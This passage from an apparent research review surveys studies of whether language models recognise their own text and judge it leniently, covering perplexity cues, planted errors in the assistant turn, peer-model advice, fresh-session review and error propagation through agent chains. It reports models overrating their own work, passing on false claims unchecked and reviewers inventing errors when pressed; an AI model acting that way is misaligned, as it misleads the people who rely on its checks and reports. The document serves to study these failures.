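Researchers have also tested whether models can recognise their own writing outside the conversation that produced it. According to *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that models could distinguish their own outputs from those of people and other models without extra training. After fine-tuning, models that recognised their own outputs better also preferred them more strongly. Also in 2024, Davidson and colleagues asked models to pick their own answers out of a set and found no consistent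 ability to do so. Lindsey says those models chose whichever answer seemed best.

Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, tested ten newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and another 100 of about 500 words. Every model then judged whether it had written each text in the whole collection. The models were right 82.1% of the time on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones, below the 90% they would have scored by always saying no.

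Models did no better when they had to pick the author from a list. They were right about 10% to 11% of the time, and random guessing would give 10%. On the longer texts, 97.7% of their guesses named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40% of the texts. In the reasoning that Bai and colleagues examined, models often associated good writing with these two families. GPT-5 also tended to deny having written a text, reasoning that it shouldn't claim authorship without being certain.

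Given these results, most models probably can't reliably name themselves as the author of a short essay. They could still recognize their own text implicitly, treating it differently without being able to identify who wrote it.

### Low surprise as a cue

One such cue is how predictable the text is to the model. The surprise of a token is −ln P(token | earlier text), so a token to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 has a surprise of 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a surprise of 4.61. Perplexity summarises this over a text of n tokens:

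perplexity = exp[−(1/n) Σ ln P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)]

A text's perplexity is 2 if a model gives every token a probability of 0.5, and 10 if it gives every token a probability of 0.1. A model usually picks tokens to which it assigns high probability, so its own text tends to have low perplexity for it. A model can respond to low perplexity without a concept of self, and another writer's text would have the same effect if it were equally predictable.

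Wataoka and colleagues argued in 2024 that low perplexity explains much of self-preference, because models acting as judges favoured low-perplexity text whoever had written it. But Ackerman and Panickssery found in 2025 that perplexity was a poor predictor of whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would claim a text as its own. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) suggest that both findings could be true because models have two separate mechanisms.

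Five chat models answered the same 20 prompts and then read their own and one another's answers. Entropy, the average surprise a model expects from the next token, was measured at each token. Low entropy means the model is confident about what comes next. All five had lower entropy when reading their own answers than when reading any other model's. The difference was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion.

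Llama-3.1-70B showed the difference in a user's turn too, but it was greatest in the assistant's turn. The base model didn't show it. G. and Lindsey also found that pushing the chat model's activations towards those for surprising tokens raised its entropy, so surprise seems to be part of the cause.

This resembles the pattern in code ratings, where a model was most lenient when it had written the patch and the patch also appeared in its own turn. One possible explanation is that greater confidence after its own text makes a model less likely to question that text, but G. and Lindsey measured confidence in the next token, not leniency or correction.

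To study explicit reports of planted text, researchers told Llama-3.1-70B to answer a question and then say whether someone else had written the start of its answer. When the question was "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting" and the planted opening was "Haggis is", the model reported the opening as planted. It stopped doing so when the researchers replaced its stored activations for the question with those for a request to describe haggis. Similar replacements had the same effect in all five subject areas they tested.

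The change worked even after the answer was complete, so the model seems to compare its answer with the stored intention only when it has to give a verdict. The part of the change related to surprise or entropy did not affect the verdict, and the rest reproduced the whole effect. A model can therefore respond to the familiarity of its own text without using that signal when asked who wrote it.

### Which inferences are safe

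If a model corrects a planted error in a user's message but not in its own turn, we can safely infer that it had the knowledge to correct the error and that the arrangement of the conversation affected whether it used that knowledge. The model didn't write the error in either place. If it detected the tampering in its own turn, it would probably be more suspicious of the error there, and the measured shortfall in corrections would understate the true one.

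We can't safely infer from planted errors how often a model would miss its own mistakes. A model will often assign a planted error low probability, while its own mistakes tend to be tokens it rated as likely. This may partly explain why Wu and colleagues' models caught fewer natural errors than planted ones.

A test that finds no leniency toward another writer's text doesn't show that the model would judge its own work fairly. Guey and Bougault avoided this problem by using drafts the models had just written, but they tested only whether the models would accept a correction.

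Recovery from a planted error also doesn't show that a model has stopped overlooking errors in its own text, since it may have recovered because the planted text looked foreign. Wang and colleagues' rewording test is some evidence against this explanation, because making the text more foreign increased detection but did not consistently increase resistance. But that test concerned preferences, and a model might respond differently to a false step in a calculation.

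A better test of self-correction would use mistakes that the model made but had the knowledge to fix. An experimenter could have a model attempt each problem many times, keep the problems it usually solves, and cut off its occasional wrong attempts just after the mistake. The model would then either continue from the mistake in its own turn or respond to the same text in a user's message. These problems may not be typical of those the model gets wrong in practice, however.

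## Whether text written by another model gets the same leniency

A planted error is text by another writer placed in the model's own turn. Models that work with other models encounter the reverse, text much like their own that is labeled as someone else's. The rival views disagree about whether a model's leniency depends on who wrote the text or on where it appears in the conversation.

Each cell of this grid lists the views that predict leniency in that case. "Training" is Tsui's view that post-training rarely taught models to correct themselves, and "judgement" is Khullar and colleagues' view that models rate their own work too favourably.

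| Who wrote the text | Assistant turn | User's message | Tool result | Shared memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model, in this conversation | Consistency, training, role label, judgement | Consistency | Consistency | Consistency |
| A copy of the model | Consistency, training, role label, judgement | Consistency | Consistency | Consistency |
| A different model | Consistency, training, role label | Consistency | Consistency | Consistency |

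Sceptics think a model misses an error because the error is hard to find, so they expect it to miss the same errors regardless of who wrote them or where they appear.

The top two rows are the same because a copy's text in the assistant turn can create the same context as the model's own text. Outside the assistant turn, only the consistency view predicts leniency, so if a model readily corrects errors there, that is evidence against this view. The judgement view differs from the training and role-label views only in the cell for a different model's text in the assistant turn.

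Researchers have mostly tested text placed in assistant and user turns. Khullar and colleagues compared different writers in both, and found strong leniency in code ratings mainly when a model's own patch appeared in its own turn. The evidence on tool results and memories comes mostly from *The Self-Correction Illusion*. The experimenters wrote the false claims themselves, so that paper can't show whether a model would accept a false claim more readily from a copy of itself than from another model.

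### An answer attributed to another model

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues found that a visible answer made a model less likely to change its mind only when the prompt described the answer as the model's own (*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, 2025).

In their two-stage task, a model first answered a question with two options, such as whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. It then received advice that supposedly came from a second model, and gave a final answer. The researchers wrote the advice themselves, making it agree with the first answer, disagree with it or contain no answer, and gave the fictional adviser a stated accuracy of between 50% and 100%. They also either left the first answer visible in the model's turn or replaced it with "xx".

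Gemma 3 12B, the most closely studied model, changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. When the advice contradicted the first answer, the rates were 85.0% hidden and 39.2% visible. When the advice was neutral, the model never changed a visible answer. GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B and the reasoning model o1-preview (42.6% hidden, 18.1% visible) also changed their answers less often when the first answer was visible.

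These rates include changes from right answers to wrong ones. Gemma got about three-quarters of the questions right at the first stage, so keeping the answer was often the correct decision. The experiment measures how strongly a model sticks to an answer, and only indirectly how often it misses errors.

A further test came closer to measuring those. The researchers asked the model which of two numbers was even, which it could always answer correctly, then replaced its answer with the wrong one. On average across the different kinds of advice, the model changed the planted answer 74.5% of the time and its own right answers 8.8% of the time. It was clearly doing more than copying the visible answer, but it left about a quarter of the errors in place.

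In the most relevant control, Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that the original answer came from another model of similar size. Gemma then changed the answer 31.3% of the time when it was hidden and 33.2% of the time when it was visible, so the effect of seeing it disappeared.

In the main experiment, the answer appears in the model's turn, and in the next message the user refers to it as "your original answer". The only changes the researchers list for the control are in that message, where the user instead attributes the answer "above" to another model. The answer itself apparently stayed in the model's turn. If nothing else changed, one sentence from the user overrode the implication that the model had written the answer.

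This result is hard to reconcile with the original consistency view, which predicts that the same letter in the same place will have the same influence. But besides changing the author, the new wording listed the other model's accuracy as unknown, just before giving the adviser's as a percentage. Gemma may have discarded the answer partly because the prompt gave no evidence that it was reliable.

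The result also seems to conflict with Khullar and colleagues' finding that stated authorship hardly affected ratings of insecure patches. However, they put those patches in a user's message, where there was little leniency to begin with, so telling a model "you wrote this" would have had to create leniency. Kumaran and colleagues instead used a statement to remove leniency that was already there. A statement about authorship may be able to cancel the effect of implied authorship without being able to create the same effect.

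The type of text may matter too. Unlike a patch, a one-letter answer contains almost nothing that could reveal who wrote it, so the model has to rely on the answer's position in the conversation and on what the prompt says. An experiment could test which explanation is right by leaving a model's own patch in its own turn but telling the model that a different model wrote it.

Kumaran and colleagues also found that disagreement from the supposed adviser had too much influence. If a model has confidence p in its answer and an adviser with accuracy r picks the other option, its new confidence should be:

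new confidence = (1 − r)p ÷ [(1 − r)p + r(1 − p)]

With p = 0.8 and r = 0.7, confidence should fall to 0.63, and the model should keep its answer. When the first answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence moved on average 2.58 times as far as the formula predicts. A drop that large would take confidence from 0.8 to about 0.37, low enough for the model to switch answers. A false claim from a peer could therefore displace a right answer even if the model reading it has no special leniency toward it.

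### Another model's reasoning inside the model's own

Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, tested longer passages on 15 open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They took a model's working on a problem it had solved, cut it off at one of five points, and added "Wait. Let me think" followed by working on a different problem. They put all of this inside the model's own thinking and let the model continue. They counted a recovery if the model still got the original problem right.

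Li and Goyal tested 15 models on 200 maths problems that all of them reliably solved. In the main test, the inserted passage was the model's own working on a different problem, and the average recovery rate was 74.9%. When the passages came from other models, the average was 74.4%, and only one model's rate changed by more than five points. That model, R1-Qwen-1.5B, recovered more often from other models' passages (68.8%) than from its own (60.6%).

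Once the text was in the assistant turn, it therefore made almost no difference which model had written it. The consistency, training and role-label views all predict this, and there is no sign here of extra leniency toward a model's own kind of writing. But the inserted working came from a different problem and didn't necessarily contain a false step. A model could be equally distracted by anyone's digressions and still be slower to notice the kind of errors it makes itself. Several of the models had also learned from the same few larger models, so the other writers weren't always very different from the model being tested.

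Recovery rates varied much more between models than between the two sources. LIMO-32B recovered 29.3% of the time and Qwen3-1.7B 98.4%, although LIMO-32B scores higher on ordinary maths tests. Losing track of the question seems to have been part of the problem. When the inserted passage came at the start, R1-Qwen-32B recovered only 21.0% of the time. Keeping the first paragraph of its original thinking, where models usually restate the question, raised this to 74.5%.

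Li and Goyal also gave models correct working from stronger models on maths problems the weaker models almost never solved alone. Even with this help, no model solved more than 9.2% of a shared set of these problems. Some passages already contained the right answer, but models still rejected it and took a wrong direction. Small models benefited no more from the working of the larger model they had learned from than from that of other models. A model that just continued whatever was in its turn should have benefited more, so these results are further evidence against the simplest version of the consistency view.

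### The same model in a fresh session

A model that reviews its work in a new conversation is like a copy reading another copy's output. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) reports the full experiment behind the near-tie between fresh and same-session reviews by Claude Opus 4.6. The experiment had four conditions and used 30 pieces of work, each with five planted errors.

| What the reviewer could see | Planted errors found | Reported errors that were real | F1 |
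|---|---|---|---|
| Only the work, in a new session | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| The session that produced the work | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| The work and the original request, in a new session | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| The session that produced the work, plus a first review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

Leniency should make a reviewer miss errors, but the fresh reviewer found no more errors than the reviewer in the original session. The fresh reviewer's slightly higher F1 came from raising fewer false alarms.

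In the latest version of the paper, Song treats only the difference between the fresh review (28.6%) and a second review in the same session (21.7%) as robust. Even that difference varied widely across the three runs, from 37.2% against 18.7% in the first to 23.7% against 23.9% in the third. Song also didn't track individual errors from one pass to the next, so the second review may have lost credit by leaving out errors that the first had already listed.

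Language is another complication, because Claude reviewed the Korean work in Korean in the original session but in English in the new ones. Using English may have helped Claude, but it may also have hurt Claude's score, because the scoring program compared the findings with Korean descriptions of the errors.

The condition with the original request is the closest to many agent systems, in which a main agent sends a subagent a task and a draft. This reviewer had no earlier turn of its own to defend, yet it found fewer errors than the reviewer in the original session. Song suggests that any context from the text's production may bias a review, but the difference is uncertain enough that it could also be due to chance.

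Claude also wrote the errors on instruction, so they need not resemble the mistakes it makes by accident.

*More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026) used the same 30 pieces to test whether a second fresh review helps. The second reviewer saw the work alone, with the first reviewer's questions, or with those questions and an author's answers. All the reviews were now in Korean, and a more generous matching program gave the single fresh review a higher F1 of 37.6%.

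| Review | Planted errors found | False alarms per piece | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fresh review | 52.9% | 5.2 | 37.6% |
| Second review with questions | 59.1% | 9.2 | 29.3% |
| Second review with questions and answers | 60.7% | 8.5 | 30.3% |
| Second review of the work alone | 62.0% | 9.7 | 26.3% |

A second review found a few more errors but raised many more false alarms. Song thinks a reviewer asked for new errors invents some when it has run out of real ones. In a pilot, reviewers who saw the questions and answers also started criticising the answers instead of the work.

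The scoring exaggerates the decline somewhat because it counts a second report of the same error against the reviewer. Excluding duplicates would narrow the gap between one and two independent reviews but probably not close it, based on a rough calculation from the averages.

### Leniency or the same gap in knowledge

A copy of a model can miss an error without being lenient toward it. If a model wrongly treats a function as returning a sorted list, every copy probably does too, and will approve code that relies on the sorting, whoever the code is attributed to.

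The follow-up experiment gives a rough idea of how much two copies overlap. When two reviewers each saw only the work, the first found an average of 2.67 of the five errors and missed 2.33. If the second had the same chance of catching each missed error as the first had of catching any error, it would have added:

(2.67 ÷ 5) × 2.33 ≈ 1.24 errors

It added 0.43. The reviewers therefore tended to miss the same errors, although neither had the work in its own turn.

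That points towards shared ignorance, but some errors are hard for every reviewer, so two models from different companies would also miss some of the same ones. To learn how much of the overlap is specific to copies, researchers have to compare copies with other models.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) distinguishes self-verification, where a model checks its own solutions, from checking by other models in the same family and by models from different families. It counts a base model and its post-trained version as different families because they often behave so differently. If a model accepted more wrong solutions from itself than from other models in its family, something specific to that model would be contributing to the leniency. If it accepted about as many from both, shared training would be a more likely cause.

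Simple averages can mislead because models make different mistakes. A weak model's errors may be easy to spot, which would make any checker look stricter with that model's text than with its own.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) tests this more carefully, using questions about medical images. Six models answered the questions, then each judged every wrong answer under the same prompt, without knowing which model had given it. The statistical analysis accounted for differences between the judging models, between the answering models and between datasets, and for some questions being especially hard for a particular model to judge.

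Models still accepted their own wrong answers more often than their general readiness to accept wrong answers would explain. Nothing identified the author, so neither stated authorship nor a position in the assistant turn can account for the result. The paper mentions shared blind spots and answer style as possible causes. A model may find a wrong answer convincing for the same reasons that it gave that answer.

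This result differs from Khullar and colleagues' finding that models in a fresh context barely favoured their own code patches. But they compared ratings of code in general, whereas this test used only wrong answers. A model may also have less to check in a medical image than in a patch, because a reviewer can trace through the code.

Related models may share habits of checking as well as gaps in knowledge. Li and Goyal trained small models on correct solutions from three larger ones. The small models did about equally well on ordinary maths problems, but those trained on solutions from AM-Thinking-32B, which recovers badly from misleading passages, picked up the same weakness even though they had seen no wrong solutions. Reinforcement learning afterwards closed the gap, possibly because it exposed the small models to their own failed attempts.

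A copy of a model can sometimes find errors that another copy missed if it gets a different task. Song used separate Claude sessions to review a draft of *Cross-Context Review*. One found 15 errors, including numbers that didn't match between the abstract and the tables. A later session focused on the references and found ten problems that the earlier one had missed. Seven entries in the bibliography had wrong or invented author names. The first reviewer may have been able to spot them, but it was looking for other things.

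Moving text out of the assistant turn can remove leniency that comes from the text's position, but it can't give the reviewing model knowledge it lacks. Catching errors that come from missing knowledge requires a source to check against or a model with different gaps in its knowledge.

### Text from outside can also go unchecked

The training and role-label views suggest that a model will be more critical of text outside its own turn, though how much more depends heavily on what it is asked to do with the text.

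Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 requests that rest on a false claim for *Knowing but Not Correcting*. One is for the features of the Tesla Model S at its launch in 2008, though the car first reached customers in 2012. DeepSeek-V3.2 corrected the date when it received the request alone. When the user also said the request was for a literature review, asked for a particular format and told the model to stick to the outline, it described the 2008 launch as fact.

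They call it correction suppression when a model corrects a claim presented alone but accepts the same claim inside a task. The rate ranged from 19.3% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 89.6% for GPT-5.1, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 31.0%.

These figures overstate how often a single request would go wrong. Each claim appeared in up to ten different task settings, and one acceptance was enough for it to count. In a separate experiment with one combined setting, GPT-5.1 accepted 30.0% of the false claims and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 4.0%. A 4% chance of failure adds up over ten independent attempts:

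1 − 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 34%

This is close to Claude's 31.0%. The task still has a large effect, since GPT-5.1 accepted only 0.7% of the claims when they came without a task.

Much of the effect came from instructions that discouraged comment, such as a request for no extra explanations. A model that leaves out a correction after such a request is partly doing what the user asked. GPT-5.1 accepted 18.3% of the claims with such an instruction, and 61.0% when the prompt also said there was no need to verify the basics, though other details of the prompt changed too. The result is still worrying for agents, because one agent may well pass on its findings and say they have already been checked.

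Chen, Lin and colleagues examined the internals of Qwen3.5-9B and found that the false words were about equally surprising to the model with and without the task. They infer that the model registered the error in both cases and that the task changed what it did next. Steering the model along a direction linked to correction raised its correction rate on suppressed claims from zero to 58.2%, but lowered its accuracy on a general knowledge and reasoning test from 77.6% to 61.0%.

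In all these requests, the false claim came from the user, so presenting text as the user's doesn't guarantee that a model will correct an error, even one it can easily recognise. Tsui's user messages contained a problem and faulty working, which gave the model a reason to solve the problem again. A request to format, summarise or extend someone's findings gives it much less reason to redo the work.

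### Errors that pass through a chain of agents

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a chain of four agents, all running on GPT-4o mini, to write financial reports. A researcher agent, the only one that could see the company filings, extracted figures from them. An analyst made calculations from those figures, a writer turned the results into prose, and a reviewer checked the report for consistency.

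Singh and Pawar planted 346 false figures in the researcher's output. In their example, they change Boeing's cost of goods sold from $63.1 billion to $71.2 billion. The analyst uses the false figure to calculate an 8.3% rise, the writer attributes the rise to disrupted supply chains, and the reviewer approves the reasoning.

They then gave the text from each stage to GPT-4o, which had to flag suspicious claims without seeing the filings. They also ran a program that compared the numbers with reference values.

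| Text from | Errors GPT-4o flagged | Errors the program flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% |

Singh and Pawar attribute the fall from 72.0% to 50.9% to the changes in the text, because a figure is easier to check than a percentage calculated from it or a sentence that explains it. The fall does not measure leniency between copies, since GPT-4o was an outside judge with no part in the chain, and a program that can't be lenient shows a similar decline.

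Some of the errors may also have dropped out of the reports, so the judge could not have flagged them. In a second version of the chain, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, only 60.7% of the planted figures reached the final report when nobody checked them. If GPT-4o mini's chain also lost figures, the errors that remained were easier to detect than the table suggests.

The later agents had little chance of catching a plausible error in any case. Even when given the raw figures, Qwen3.5-397B, the best model tested as a judge, flagged 87.0% of the errors. Models did best on percentages that had become obviously implausible. A large company's costs can easily be 15% higher than someone expects, so without the filing there may be no reason to suspect an error.

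In the Gemini chain, a program that checked the numbers after every agent cut error survival from 60.7% to 16.2%, with most detections at the first handover. A check at the end left survival at 58.4%, but it was designed only to detect errors, not correct them, so it could hardly have done much better. The experiment supports checking figures before another agent builds on them. It is weaker evidence of how well a final check would work if someone could act on it.

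Every agent within a chain used the same model, so the results can't show whether a chain of different models would have caught more errors. The instructions also didn't ask the analyst or the writer to question what they received. If those agents had been given the filings and told to check the text against them, they might have removed errors instead of passing them on.

### One false claim arriving in three ways

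Suppose one copy of a model is pricing an order and writes that 16 licences at $5 each cost $96, when the correct figure is $80. A second copy must add a $4 fee and report the total, which should be $84.

If the first copy's sentence arrives as a message under the user label, the training and role-label views predict that the second copy will correct it, and models usually did correct such errors in Tsui's tests. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, the two models tested adopted false claims from outside their own working at most 3.3% of the time. But if the message is only a request to add the fee and return the total, the second copy may well answer $100. The models in *Knowing but Not Correcting* similarly accepted false premises while completing a task. If the message gives the $96 without the price or the number of licences, the second copy can't check it.

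An agent might instead read the sentence as an entry in shared memory. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, models were especially good at naming errors under a memory label, but they had been asked to audit their reasoning. An agent normally reads its memory in order to use it. If its instructions describe the stored notes as reliable, it has a reason to accept the $96 that the models in those experiments lacked. A false entry can also reach every agent that later reads the memory, so Singh and Pawar recommend checking claims before storing them.

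Finally, the software might load the first copy's conversation into the second copy, with the $96 still in the assistant turn, so nothing in the context reveals the handover. Every view except the sceptics' predicts some leniency here. The user could add that another model wrote the previous turn. In Kumaran and colleagues' control, this removed the attachment to a visible answer, but it is unknown whether it would also work on a page of calculations.

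In each case, the second copy can multiply 5 by 16. If the first copy had instead misremembered the supplier's discount rules, the second would probably misremember them the same way, and the total would be wrong however the claim was presented.
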